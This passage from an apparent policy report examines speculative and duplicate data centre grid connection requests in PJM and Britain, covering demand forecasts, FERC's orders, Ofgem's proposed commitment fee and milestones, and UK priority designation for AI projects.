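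PJM's board expects the shortage to worsen. It considered leaving some new large loads out of the auction but concluded that prices would probably stay at the top of the range anyway. However, the board relied on the same demand projections, so its view doesn't show how much of the shortage is real.

Overestimating demand could become more expensive if PJM makes longer commitments. In January 2026, the White House and the region's governors asked PJM to hold an extra auction that would give new power plants 15 years of price certainty. Power Magazine reports that PJM filed a plan for such a purchase on 31 July. If PJM bought capacity in an ordinary auction for a data centre that was never built, it could correct the mistake the following year, but under a 15-year commitment someone would have to keep paying for that capacity.

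### Paying for the lines

An unbuilt data centre can also raise transmission costs, even if PJM never counts it in an auction. Each utility plans upgrades to its own network, and PJM checks only that they do not harm the wider grid. Customers in the utility's zone then share the cost according to their demand at peak times.

Suppose a zone has a peak demand of 10,000 MW and annual transmission costs of $1 billion, or $100,000 per MW. The utility builds an upgrade for a new 300 MW data centre, adding $30 million a year to those costs. If the data centre opens, the $1.03 billion is spread over 10,300 MW and the charge stays at $100,000 per MW. If it never opens, the charge rises to $103,000 and existing customers pay the whole $30 million.

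Buckeye, an electricity cooperative in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in the Virginia utility Dominion's zone, driven largely by data centres, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. This investment was not necessarily wasted, since lines built for data centres that open are an ordinary cost of growth, although people may still disagree about who should pay for them.

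### How much of the demand is real?

In its 2025 forecast, PJM expected peak demand to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 GW of the increase. Some of this growth is clearly real. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), drawing on comments from ComEd's parent company, reports that data centre demand in the area ComEd serves around Chicago grew by 27 per cent a year up to June 2025. That figure measures demand on the network, which is much better evidence of growth than a list of applications.

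A Harvard-led study estimated that 403 of the largest American data centres together used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year, an average of 9.4 GW, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM expects its own region to add about three times as much in six years. The comparison is rough because the study covers average use at one class of data centre, while PJM forecasts peak demand.

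No published count of duplicate requests appears to exist for PJM or for the United States as a whole. The available evidence comes from developers, utilities and analysts, who measure different things.

Developers mainly explain why duplicates occur. The developer who spoke to a reporter about selling space years before connection gave a good reason to apply in several regions, but one account isn't enough to tell how many others do the same. Some of the biggest customers say duplicate requests hurt them. Companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Crusoe, an AI data centre builder, told FERC that clear study costs, proof of readiness or penalties would deter speculative or duplicate requests. They know the industry well, but rich companies may also benefit from entry requirements that smaller rivals can't meet.

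Utilities' figures are more useful when they record signed contracts, as AEP Ohio's do. But the 5.5 GW gap between AEP Ohio's forecast and its contracts includes demand from any customers who withdrew because of cost or delay, so it does not measure duplicate requests.

Other utilities in PJM have reported steep increases without a similar test. AES Ohio forecast more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak. ComEd's latest submission showed 11 GW of additional demand by 2040, 6 GW more than its submission a year earlier. Either figure could be right, but a forecast that more than doubles in a year is a poor basis for lines that last decades.

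National tallies are even harder to interpret, because nobody can yet check the estimate of up to ten requests for each data centre that is eventually built, and utilities count requests too differently for anyone to add their forecasts together.

Regional expectations look hard to reconcile. Two trade groups for grid technology told FERC that PJM might host as much as 70 per cent of future American data centre development. If PJM's 30 GW were 70 per cent of the total, the rest of the country would add only about 13 GW, yet Texas alone had more than 190 GW in its first group study. The figures use different dates and methods, and 70 per cent is the top of a range, so they don't prove that developers have applied in both places. But for both expectations to be right, many of the projects that Texas is planning for would have to fail or start after 2030.

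### How PJM checks what utilities send it

PJM's board approved stricter checks on the demand forecast in January 2026. PJM (2026) told FERC that many of these checks were already in use, and the board wanted the rest ready for the 2027 forecast.

The test depends on when the data centre is due to open. If it will open in a year covered by the coming auction, PJM considers it only if the customer has signed a supply or construction contract and made a real financial commitment, such as posting collateral. A project due to open later, but within eight years, can count without a construction commitment if it has passed demonstrable milestones. PJM may count fewer megawatts to reflect the uncertainty.

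PJM also allows for sites that draw less power than they request. It typically counts 70 per cent of the requested capacity, unless the utility supplies evidence for another figure, and assumes that a site takes three years to build up its demand. A 300 MW request would therefore eventually add 210 MW to the forecast. This correction is sensible for a real data centre but does little about duplicates. Five requests for the same 300 MW site would still add 1,050 MW, of which 840 MW would be phantom demand.

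Under a separate rule on duplicates, utilities must ask customers that lack a supply contract or construction commitment whether they have made other requests for the same project, inside or outside PJM. If they have, the utility must report how many sites and megawatts are duplicates. If it gives neither the numbers nor a good explanation, PJM removes all of those requests from the forecast.

This gives utilities a strong reason to ask, but PJM still relies on the customer's answer. PJM can compare submissions from its own utilities, and the new rules require confidentiality agreements to let utilities share information about large loads with it. It cannot check applications in Texas or Georgia in the same way. A developer that applied through several companies might also be hard to trace. A developer that signed contracts at two sites while planning to build at only one would not have to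 answer the question.

The checks include a review by state regulators, who may know more about local projects, though each state can decide whether to respond. PJM has also planned to compare its totals with national forecasts and projections of equipment supply. That comparison could show that utilities together expect more data centres than chip and transformer makers could equip, but it would not show which projects to remove.

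The changes have so far had little effect on the total. In its 2026 forecast, PJM lowered expected peak demand in 2030 by 875 MW, which it attributed to forecasting improvements. That is less than 3 per cent of the growth it had previously expected. Most of the original forecast may have been sound, or the new checks may still be missing a lot of overstated demand. PJM will not know which until the data centres are due to open.

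### FERC's orders and PJM's replies

Energy Secretary Chris Wright started the federal process in October 2025 by sending FERC a proposal for national rules. In June 2026, FERC instead ordered each of the six grid operators it regulates to defend its existing rules or propose new ones.

| Date | Action | Treatment of speculative or duplicate requests |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | Energy Department proposal | Uniform study deposits, proof of readiness and withdrawal penalties for loads of 20 MW or more |
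| 18 June 2026 | FERC's orders to six grid operators | Concern that existing rules don't deter such requests; suggested fees, milestones and disclosure |
| 9 October 2026 | FERC rejects most of PJM's plan | Reported reasons concern state authority and discrimination |
| 16 November 2026 | PJM's new proposal | A registry of large loads and a joint study with power plants |

Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that Wright modelled the deposits and penalties in his proposal on Order No. 2023, FERC's reform of power plant queues. The proposal would also have made large loads pay the full cost of the upgrades they needed. By April, FERC's staff had reviewed more than 3,500 pages of comments on it, according to T&D World's *FERC Targets June 2026 Action on Large Load Interconnection Proceeding*.

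In its June order, FERC found that PJM's rules appeared to be "unjust and unreasonable", the legal standard for requiring changes. It was concerned that speculative requests could slow studies, distort forecasts and leave other customers paying for unused lines. Morgan Lewis's *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) describes the same concern about speculative and duplicate requests across the group of orders.

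FERC asked PJM to explain why it should not have a non-refundable application fee and readiness requirements (milestones, financial commitments or both) that become stricter as a study progresses. It also asked about requiring disclosure of any "substantially similar" request for the same customer, and cited the Texas rule as a model. Unlike PJM's forecast check, the disclosure requirement would apply when someone requested transmission service, so PJM could learn about a duplicate before it studied the request.

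FERC did not set the size of the fee. It had already approved charges at the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) and found that SPP's deposits would discourage speculation. Developers there pay a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit for the main study, and another $200,000 if the site needs a more detailed study of its electrical behaviour. For a 300 MW site, the total is about $1,000 per MW, compared with $50,000 per MW in Texas. Ohio's experience suggests that even a small charge can clear out abandoned requests, but it seems unlikely to stop a developer that expects to sell its place in the queue for millions.

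In the orders, FERC also asked for a standard agreement that would make the transmission customer responsible for the cost of upgrades even if the expected demand does not appear. This could deter speculation more than a study fee, because the customer's risk would increase with the amount of construction. However, the customer is often the data centre's utility, which would need its own contract to pass the risk on to the developer.

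PJM was meanwhile preparing a wider plan for the shortage of generating capacity. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of it, including a proposed interim service and rules for customers that bring their own new capacity. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC thought the plan to cut supply to large loads without matching generation intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory. The decision offers little guidance on duplicate requests, but it is very important to anyone who wants to attach conditions to grid access.

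FERC had allowed grid operators to request an extension of its August deadline by up to 90 days, to mid-November. PJM and several others filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM listed speculative requests among the problems its proposal was meant to solve. Under the proposal, PJM would study large loads and new power plants in a single 12-month process. This is a considerable change from January, when its board decided against creating a separate queue for large loads.

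PJM would also create a registry of loads of 50 MW or more at one location. The registry would record each site's existing level of service, and PJM would study any new or increased request. This may create an incentive to overstate existing service, since a site with a higher recorded level might be able to grow without another study. The registry does not exist yet, so no one has reported this happening.

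The joint study could make duplicates inside PJM easier to find, since engineers would examine many requests together. It could also let a speculative data centre disrupt plans for a power plant, if the plant's study assumed the data centre would be there. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the proposed "mega queue" would slow both new generation and customer connections. He works for a trade association of corporate energy buyers, whose members want power quickly, but FERC has also favoured speed. In June, FERC suggested that studies for large loads should take no more than 60 to 90 days and that applicants should be able to apply at any time.

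The other grid operators concentrated on flexible demand, clearer costs and customers that bring their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, reports that all six had filed by 19 November. It describes the filings as "pricing out phantom queues", which is premature because none of the new proposals has yet been tested. PJM asked FERC for a decision within 120 days and expects to accept the first applications under the new process in late November 2027.

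### Why there is no single national queue

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states. FERC regulates wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power, and transmission between states. States regulate retail sales to final customers, decide who may make those sales and control where developers can build data centres. A data centre that buys from its local utility is a retail customer, but it may need upgrades to lines that FERC regulates.

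In its June orders, FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid companies study transmission service for large loads, because the resulting upgrades affect federal transmission charges. It claimed this authority even when a utility makes the request on a data centre's behalf. FERC did not decide how much authority it has over other parts of the connection process, and it left the terms of retail supply to the states.

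The division also limits what a state can achieve alone. Ohio's minimum bill can help protect AEP Ohio's other retail customers, but it doesn't necessarily protect a cooperative that pays for some of the same regional lines. The Kansas state regulator similarly warned FERC that if a grid operator builds regional lines for data centres that never arrive, existing customers may have to pay for them despite Kansas's minimum payments for large loads.

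FERC could use its authority over transmission to build a partial register. In its June orders, it suggested publishing the total demand from proposed large loads in each zone, along with the upgrades they need and the cost of those upgrades. The suggested definition of a large load covers new sites of at least 50 MW connected above 69 kilovolts, but excludes those built alongside a power plant. A developer could avoid the definition by building several 45 MW sites. Nobody could use the public totals to match a request in Ohio with a duplicate in Virginia, though officials could match them if grid operators shared customers' identities.

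A national register would need to cover more than the six grid operators. The orders did not apply to utilities outside those regions, including much of the Southeast, and FERC has little authority over the main Texas grid, which has the longest known list of requests. Registration under the reliability rules of NERC, the standards body, is another option, but it would not create a common queue.

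Reserving capacity would be harder still. PJM can tell utilities how much demand to cut in an emergency, but it has no authority to choose which retail customers lose power. FERC must also prevent transmission terms that are "unduly discriminatory or preferential". A scheme that gave AI developers earlier connections in return for accepting safety conditions would presumably be challenged under that rule, and its supporters would have to justify the difference in treatment. Congress could pass a law permitting such a scheme. Under current law, a national scheme would need cooperation from FERC and from regulators in Texas and the other states, and a developer refused in one state could still apply in another.

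## Britain: a commitment fee and progress milestones for data centres

Britain has fewer legal obstacles to a single national rule than the United States. Ofgem regulates the electricity networks throughout Great Britain, and the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 temporarily lets it change existing connection contracts. On 29 July 2026, Ofgem proposed to use this power against speculative and non-viable data centre projects. Developers of large projects would have to put up hundreds of thousands of pounds per megawatt when they accept a connection offer, and later show that they have a customer, equipment and finance.

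Ofgem planned to decide later in 2026, but no decision appears to have followed by late November.

### A queue larger than national demand

Demand with a connection contract grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, nearly three times Britain's peak demand of 45 GW. Almost all the growth was on the high-voltage transmission network, where contracted demand rose from 17 GW to 97 GW. It rose from 24 GW to 29 GW on the local distribution networks.

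About 73 GW of the queue consists of data centres, in roughly 315 projects. The rest is mainly hydrogen plants, industry and transport. Ofgem breaks down the data centres by size:

| Size of project | Projects | Capacity (GW) | Share of data centre capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 MW | 58 | 1.4 | 2% |
| 50–100 MW | 51 | 3.5 | 5% |
| 100–500 MW | 166 | 36.6 | 50% |
| Over 500 MW | 40 | 31.4 | 43% |

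Other published totals are higher. An Ofgem press release on the day of the consultation put data centres at "at least" 80 GW, although it also mentioned the 73 GW figure. Capacity's *UK energy regulator promises power crackdown for data centres* quotes an Ofgem director who spoke of 100 GW earlier in the year. The 73 GW figure seems the safest to use because it is the only one broken down by project.

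Building all 73 GW at Ofgem's average cost would take £693 billion, or about 23 per cent of the UK's annual economic output. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together were expected to spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. The government estimates that the country will need only 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026).

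### How a landowner profits without building

Ofgem identifies five broad types of developer in the queue:

- Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. They build their own data centres, buy sites that others have prepared, and rent space.
- Co-location providers run data centres and lease the capacity to hyperscalers and other customers. Some find a customer before they build and others do not.
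- Energy and infrastructure developers come from neighbouring industries and look for a hyperscaler or co-location provider to develop the site with them.
- Powered land developers are the firms, described earlier, that prepare connected sites for sale.
- Independent landowners try to do the same with land they already own or control, often with help from an advisory firm.

Ofgem does not say how much of the 73 GW belongs to each type, so the share held by firms that intend to sell is unknown.

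A landowner with a field near a substation has traditionally been able to apply for a 100 MW connection for little more than the cost of the studies and administration. With a connection offer and planning permission, the landowner can sell the field at a much higher price without raising the £950 million needed to build the data centre. The landowner loses little if no buyer appears.

Developers pursue several sites in case they can't get land, planning permission or power for one of them. Each extra connection request makes grid capacity scarcer, which raises the value of land that already has a connection. That gives companies more reason to apply, whether they plan to build or to sell.

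### From batteries to data centres

Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers with projects totalling at least 9 GW in the transmission queue switched their requests from batteries to data centres without having to rejoin the queue.

Several companies and organisations told Ofgem that more battery projects were likely to switch, partly because of the earlier reform of the generator queue. A developer could avoid that reform's limits by turning a battery project into a data centre, because the limits didn't apply to demand. The reform can't explain all 9 GW of switches, because some happened before Ofgem approved it in April 2025. The rising value of data centre sites was probably enough to prompt those earlier switches.

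A developer that can switch technologies so readily may care more about the grid connection than about what it builds. But a switch does not prove that a project is speculative, because a site with a strong connection may suit either use and the owner may have found a real customer.

Ofgem has also proposed a fee for batteries, which would start at £3,000 per MW and could rise to £25,000, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ofgem Proposes New Commitment Fee To Tackle Battery Storage Queue Oversubscription* (2026). If only the battery fee took effect, it would give battery developers another reason to switch to data centres. If the data centre fee took effect too, a 100 MW battery project would owe between £300,000 and £2.5 million, but at least £23.75 million if it became a data centre, and it might also lose its place in the queue by switching.

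### What a 100 MW project would have to put up

Ofgem calculates the commitment fee as:

Fee = capacity in MW × £9.5 million × chosen percentage

The £9.5 million is the average capital cost per megawatt, which Ofgem calculated from developers' estimates. Ofgem proposes a fee of 2.5% to 7.5% of that cost, or £237,500 to £712,500 per MW. A 100 MW data centre costs £950 million on this basis, so its developer would have to put up between £23.75 million and £71.25 million.

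The fee is a form of security that the developer would get back at energisation. The developer would provide the full amount as cash, a letter of credit or a performance bond when it accepted a connection offer. If the project left the queue or broke the rules, the developer would forfeit the money, and Ofgem would use it to reduce the transmission charges that consumers pay.

The fee would apply to data centres of 40 MW or more, which account for 99 per cent of the data centre capacity in the queue. It would include data centres connected to local networks if they affect the transmission system. Ofgem found only five projects above 40 MW that would be exempt because they do not affect that system.

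Existing projects would have to pay too. A developer that had already signed a connection offer would have three months after the fee took effect to lodge the money, and one with an unsigned offer would have two. Either could withdraw without paying before the fee took effect. Projects within six months of energisation would be exempt.

Ofgem admits that the choice of percentage is a matter of judgement. It looked at comparable charges abroad, including €40,000 per MW in Spain, $50,000 in Texas and apparently $70,000 in Georgia. Even the bottom of the British range is several times higher than these. Ofgem understands that Spain's charge has had a limited effect on the data centre queue there, and considers the American charges too recent to judge.

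A flat rate would also be a larger share of some projects' costs than others. For the 19 projects above 500 MW in the responses to NESO's mandatory request for information, developers expected to spend an average of about £7.5 million per MW, so the fee would be about 3.2 to 9.6 per cent of the cost. Ofgem decided against basing the fee on each developer's own cost estimate because developers could understate it to pay less.

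### Why Ofgem chose a lump sum

Ofgem had asked for views on four designs in February 2026. Of the 120 respondents, 76 supported some kind of fee, 14 opposed it and 30 took no position. Ofgem soon dropped a non-refundable fee, which had the most opposition, because it would give developers less reason to make progress or to leave voluntarily, and raised legal questions. Ofgem scored the other three out of five on each of its aims:

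| Aim | Lump sum, refunded at energisation | Refunded in stages | Rising over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage weak projects | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Encourage developers to leave when a project fails | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Encourage timely progress | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Simplicity | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 14 |

The three designs tie at 11 points if simplicity is left out. Ofgem therefore has a good case that the lump sum is easiest to run, but its scores do not show that the lump sum would deal with speculation better overall. The lump sum had the support of 18 respondents, compared with 36 for the rising fee and 31 for staged refunds.

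One clear advantage of the rising fee is that each increase makes the developer reconsider whether the project is worth continuing. With a lump sum, the developer makes that decision mainly at the start. A developer that has lodged £23.75 million and then loses its customer has a strong reason to stay in the queue and look for a buyer, because leaving would cost it the whole amount.

Ofgem also considered charging larger projects a higher rate. It preferred a single rate per megawatt because higher bands would encourage developers to split projects and it had too little cost data to set them. It mentioned auctions as another way to discover what scarce grid capacity is worth, but left them out of this round of reform.

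### The cost to a developer that does build

A developer that completes its project gets the fee back but cannot use the money in the meantime. Ofgem estimated what this would cost a hypothetical 100 MW data centre whose developer deposits the fee in cash at the end of 2026. It set the assumed rent and running costs so that the project would return about 15 per cent a year without the fee. Net present value is the project's expected profit in today's money, after allowing for the return investors require.

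| Connection year | Return with no fee | Return with 2.5% fee | Return with 7.5% fee | Fall in net present value with 7.5% fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 14.7% | 14.5% | 14.2% | £210m to £192m |
| 2032 | 14.7% | 14.3% | 13.6% | £163m to £131m |
| 2035 | 14.7% | 14.0% | 13.0% | £127m to £84m |

Ofgem concludes that the fee would not materially harm viable projects. Even the lowest return in the table is above 10.95 per cent, the figure Ofgem uses for the average cost of capital. Cash is also the most expensive way to lodge the fee, and a shorter queue might bring connection dates forward.

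The conclusion is reasonable for the project in the model, but Ofgem assumed a comfortable margin for that project, and the model can't show how many real projects have thinner margins. The projects that wait longest would also lose the most, and a long wait may result from slow network construction rather than anything the developer has done.

Developers already provide a separate security to cover the network company's spending if they withdraw. Ofgem calculated that, for 19 data centres, this security averages 11.2 per cent of capital cost under the current method, with a median of 7.9 per cent. A rule change that Ofgem has yet to decide on would reduce the average to about 0.2 per cent at the start of a project. Adding a 7.5 per cent commitment fee would bring the total to about 7.7 per cent, slightly below the current median.

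These figures seem to conflict with Ofgem's claim that a place in the queue is cheap. The sample is small, and the current securities range from 0.9 to 46 per cent. Projects that need little new network may hold most of the cheap places. If so, the two reforms together would raise the price of those places and lower it for projects that need expensive upgrades.

### Who would leave the queue?

Ofgem has not forecast how many gigawatts the fee would remove from the queue, and says it has no target. It expects the fee to most affect firms that accumulate connected land in the hope of selling it. They would have to build, sell to someone who will, or leave the queue.

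The effect on such a firm depends on how many of its sites it expects to sell. If it holds five 100 MW sites, sells one and abandons the other four after lodging the fee, it forfeits £95 million at the bottom of the range and £285 million at the top. To cover that loss, the profit on the one sale would have to be at least 10 per cent of the cost of building the data centre at the bottom of the range, and 30 per cent at the top. Ofgem does not publish resale values, but a firm that relies on selling one site in five looks very hard to sustain at the top of the range, while one that can sell four in five might carry on.

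Hyperscalers and co-location providers could afford the fee more easily, but some of them also hold more sites than they will develop. Ofgem expects them to drop some sites and request more realistic amounts of power. It argues that a company unable to put up the money probably lacks a customer or financial backing, so lenders and investors would in effect test each project's prospects. This is plausible, although lenders may also refuse a company simply because it is new.

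In its press release, Ofgem predicts a similar impact to the wider connections reforms, which it credits with moving about 7.8 GW of projects forward by an average of six years. The comparison may not hold, because the generator reform could exclude ready projects that exceeded the government's plan, while the fee and milestones do not limit how many data centres can qualify.

### Ways to avoid the fee

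The simplest way to evade the rules would be to call a data centre something else. A director of every demand project would therefore have to sign a letter stating whether the project is a data centre. If NESO or the network company discovered a false statement before energisation, the project would lose its contract. Ofgem thinks few developers could keep up the pretence, because engineers exchange detailed specifications and design each connection around the equipment that will use it. If a falsely declared data centre were still connected, Ofgem might consider disconnecting it.

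Developers could also avoid the fee by keeping each application below the 40 MW threshold. A developer would owe between about £71 million and £214 million for a 300 MW campus, but nothing for eight separate applications of 37.5 MW. Finding eight connections would be awkward and expensive, though perhaps less expensive than the fee. Ofgem says it will watch for a rise in applications just below the threshold and may change it in response. The milestones would apply from 10 MW of computing equipment, so these smaller sites would still have to show progress.

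A data centre that became a different kind of project would also forfeit its fee, as if it had left the queue. One that reduced its request would forfeit the fee on the megawatts it gave up. A company that asked for 600 MW when it needed 300 MW would lose at least £71 million if it later corrected the figure.

That should discourage inflated requests at the start, but it may also discourage companies from handing back capacity they find they don't need. Since Ofgem would refund the fee at energisation, a company might do better to keep all 600 MW until then. The proposal includes nothing like Ohio's minimum bill to make the company pay for the unused half afterwards.

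If Ofgem or NESO later raised the fee, developers that did not want to pay the difference could also leave within three months and recover what they had already lodged. Ofgem is considering whether to return their other cancellation charges too, but worries that weak projects would then stay in the queue and wait for an increase. Refunding the fee itself seems to carry the same risk.

### Evidence of a customer, equipment and money

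The fee tests a developer's commitment mainly at the start, and the milestones would test it again as the connection date approached. A developer that missed a milestone could lose its place in the queue. The milestones would add to existing deadlines, such as those for planning permission.

| Evidence | If the connection is 2–3 years away at signing | If it is 5 or more years away |
|---|---|---|
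| Business model, and a non-binding agreement with a compute offtaker | 6 months after signing | 6 months after signing |
| Order for long-lead electrical equipment | 12 months before connection | 30 months before connection |
| Finance and technical design; binding customer contract for sites to be leased or sold | 9 months before connection | 18 months before connection |

Ofgem proposes two pathways because developers have different ways of showing that someone will use the site. On the self-operation pathway, a developer would have to show that it or a company in its group will run the data centre. On the lease or sale pathway, it would have to show a credible route to a tenant, buyer or outside operator, first with something like a memorandum of understanding and later with a binding contract. A project with both self-operated space and space for lease or sale could use both pathways.

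Ofgem prefers to require that the binding contract cover at least 20 per cent of the site's computing capacity for at least a year, which is still a modest commitment for a building that will last decades. It also considered accepting a contract for any amount and any length of time, which would be weak evidence, and requiring 50 per cent for a year, which might exclude co-location sites with many small customers.

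The equipment milestone would require a real order for equipment that can take a long time to deliver, such as transformers and switchgear. Ofgem has not set a minimum quantity, because two sites of the same size may use quite different equipment. A developer might therefore try to pass with a small order. NESO or the local network company would judge whether the order fits the project.

To show financial capability, the developer or a parent company backing the project would need an investment-grade credit rating of at least BBB- from S&P or Fitch, or Baa3 from Moody's. This is less strict than the A- and A3 ratings that AEP Ohio asks for. A project without a rating could instead show legally binding support, such as a letter of credit, but Ofgem has yet to decide whether the amount should depend on the project's size. To show technical capability, the developer would need an independent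 body to certify the design against one of three recognised standards.

Ofgem decided not to ask for this evidence when developers apply, since many genuine projects would not have it yet. Respondents had pointed out that a customer may refuse to sign until the developer can promise power, while the developer can't get the power without showing that it has a customer. Asking for a non-binding agreement first and a contract later is a sensible way to deal with this.

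The drawback is a long period with little scrutiny. Suppose a powered land developer signed in January 2027 for a connection in January 2035. It would need a non-binding agreement by July 2027, but it would not have to order equipment until July 2032 or have a binding agreement with a customer until July 2033. On Ofgem's timetable, the first deadline after July 2027 would be in January 2031, for starting the planning process. For those three and a half years, little except the fee would discourage the developer from keeping its place in the queue.

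Developers could also use the pathways to gain time, for example by claiming that they will run a site themselves and later deciding to sell it. Ofgem would therefore allow only one change of pathway. The developer would then have six months to supply any evidence already due under the new pathway.

### Why there is no test of past performance

Some respondents wanted Ofgem to consider whether a developer had completed data centres before. A few suggested limiting new applications from companies that repeatedly failed to progress. Such a test would directly target developers who repeatedly collect queue places and abandon them, but Ofgem dropped it because it could shut out new companies and foreign ones with no record in Britain.

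The milestones may make a fairer version possible. Ofgem is considering whether to use milestone records to identify developers that repeatedly change pathway or fail to make progress. Everyone would start with a clean record, so an experienced foreign company would not be at a disadvantage. A developer could still try to escape a poor record by setting up a new company for each site, as many already do for financing reasons, so Ofgem would have to trace each company's owners.

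### Reactions and the delayed decision

The industry largely agrees that there is a problem. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, calls the reforms urgent in *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026). It reported in *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* that some projects wait up to eight years for a connection.

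There is more disagreement about whether the fee and milestones would also remove good projects. *Datacentre Connections* (2026), by the economics consultancy Frontier Economics, accepts that speculative projects tie up valuable capacity but argues that the fee risks creating a different problem. Its subtitle, "Of babies and bathwater?", suggests the concern is losing good projects along with speculative ones. *Pay to Stay* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the fee as very substantial and the milestones as stringent, and expects "an outright cull" of the queue.

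Ofgem responds that a low fee would leave consumers to bear the costs of speculation, while even 2.5 per cent puts enough money at risk to deter weak projects. It has asked developers for evidence on whether a fee at the top of the range would harm viable projects. Their replies are important because the model of a single profitable data centre isn't enough to answer that question.

A developer can lose its customer through no fault of its own. In October 2026, Microsoft withdrew from a deal over a planned £2 billion AI data centre at Loughton, in Essex. Legal 500 reports that the local network company had apparently warned the developer that enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s. Under the proposed rules, a developer in that position would have to find another customer or forfeit the fee. Ofgem's proposed exemptions are for projects that are well advanced or close to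 energisation, so they would not help a developer whose customer left because of grid delays.

The consultation closed on 16 September. On 28 October, the government said in a policy paper that it would support both the fee and the milestones, and promised faster connections for designated projects. The fee was still a proposal on 21 November, according to Legal 500, and Ofgem had not announced where in the range it would set the fee.

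## Britain: grid capacity reserved for projects the government selects

The fee and milestones would test whether a developer is serious, but they would not determine which serious project connects first. In March 2026, the UK government proposed to make some of those decisions itself by naming nationally important projects, including AI data centres, and giving them priority for scarce grid capacity. This appears to be the closest existing model of reserving power for AI on policy grounds.

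On 28 October, the government published its response to the consultation alongside HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), a policy paper on what developers must offer in return. The government still has to designate its list of projects through a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation. It does not appear to have done so by late November, and Legal 500 reported on 21 November that the definition of "strategic" was still unsettled.

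### Three ways to connect sooner

The plan relies on two powers in the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025. The government would list its chosen projects in a policy document and use the first power to designate it as strategic, which would require NESO and the network companies to have regard to it when they manage connections. The second power, which is temporary, lets the government or Ofgem rewrite the connection rules so that NESO could give the listed projects priority.

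The UK government illustrated the three proposed forms of priority with invented projects:

| Form of priority | Example | Connection without priority | Connection with priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserving future capacity | 500 MW for a new AI Growth Zone | No place yet, because the developer has no land | 2034 |
| Reallocating released capacity | 200 MW AI data centre | 100 MW in 2031, 100 MW in 2033 | 2029 |
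| Reallocating released capacity | 50 MW for a port | 2040 | 2036 |
| Priority in a group study | 100 MW green steel plant | 2038 | 2033 |

NESO makes a reservation by setting aside a connection point and a placeholder position in the queue for a project that has not applied. In the example, NESO guarantees the cost of the works so that the network company can start building. The developer buys its land in 2028, applies for a connection, and takes over the contract and its liabilities from NESO.

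Reallocation depends on another project leaving. In the AI data centre example, a 200 MW project due to connect in 2029 drops out. Under the current rules, NESO would offer the capacity to the next project in line, a 100 MW data centre. Under the proposed rules, the AI data centre would get all 200 MW. The smaller project would keep its original date of 2031 but lose the chance to connect earlier.

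In a group study, a designated project would rank ahead of the others. The steel plant is one of seven projects in an area where only three can connect before a major upgrade is completed in 2038. It would normally rank fifth, based on when it obtained its land, but designation moves it to first. The project previously ranked third would drop to fourth and presumably have to wait until 2038, which the government does not mention.

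Designation would not guarantee a project an earlier connection date. Released capacity helps only if it is close enough to the project and suits the project's design, and the network company may be unable to build the remaining equipment any faster.

### How a project gets on the list

NESO can already designate some projects itself, such as those critical to security of supply. To do so, it must consult the public for at least 28 days, publish its reasons and submit its decision to Ofgem, which can reject it. The government's draft rules would waive these steps for demand projects that ministers choose. A minister would send NESO a direction that names the project and explains how it fits a designated plan. The government would publish its choices, but neither NESO nor Ofgem could reject them.

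The government has not settled the criteria for the list. The best guide to them is the Connections Accelerator Service, a pilot that began in December 2025 and helps important projects look for faster ways to connect, such as a non-firm supply. It supports projects including data centres, prisons and hospitals, and some of them may later join the list.

To use the service, a project needs a sponsor, usually a government department or a regional mayor's authority. The sponsor must make sure the project is credible and its figures are accurate. Officials then score the project from 1 to 4 on each relevant criterion and add up the scores. The economic criteria are capital investment, long-term jobs "created or safeguarded", and how well the project's sector fits the government's industrial strategy. A project can also qualify on social grounds if it contributes to one of the government's goals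 other than growth. Officials can add a "boost" for national security or exceptional public interest.

Projects that meet the minimum criteria go on regional lists. Officials consult the network companies and choose a small number, taking account of urgency and whether each project can be delivered. The scored criteria do not include finance or a buyer for the computing capacity, so a project could score highly without either.

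The government's list would also include AI Growth Zones, areas where it prioritises large AI data centres and offers help with planning and grid access. The March consultation sets no minimum standard for becoming a zone, but the 500 MW example suggests the government might commit capacity before a developer has secured land or applied for a connection. In that example, officials have found a part of the grid that could supply the power by 2034, and they know of an established developer with credible plans. The developer would fail the readiness test that ordinary projects face because it has neither land nor a connection application.

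### No condition on AI safety

Strategic data centres must meet the Covenant's five tests to qualify for extra support. The tests cover energy costs, investment in the local community, environmental standards, jobs and British suppliers, and security. None of the published conditions concerns the safety of AI models.

The security test comes closest to an AI governance condition. According to Legal 500, it includes secure computing for public services such as the NHS, sharing information with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre, and stronger cyber security than the usual baseline. These terms would help protect a site and the services that depend on it, but Legal 500 does not mention any duty to evaluate models or report training runs. HM Treasury cites the UK's AI Security Institute as a national strength, but summaries of the tests describe no role for it.

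Strategic data centres would have to report each year on energy and water use, efficiency, emissions, reused heat and participation in schemes to adjust demand. Officials could use the energy figures to estimate roughly how much computing a site can do, but they could not tell from an annual total whether the site was training a model.

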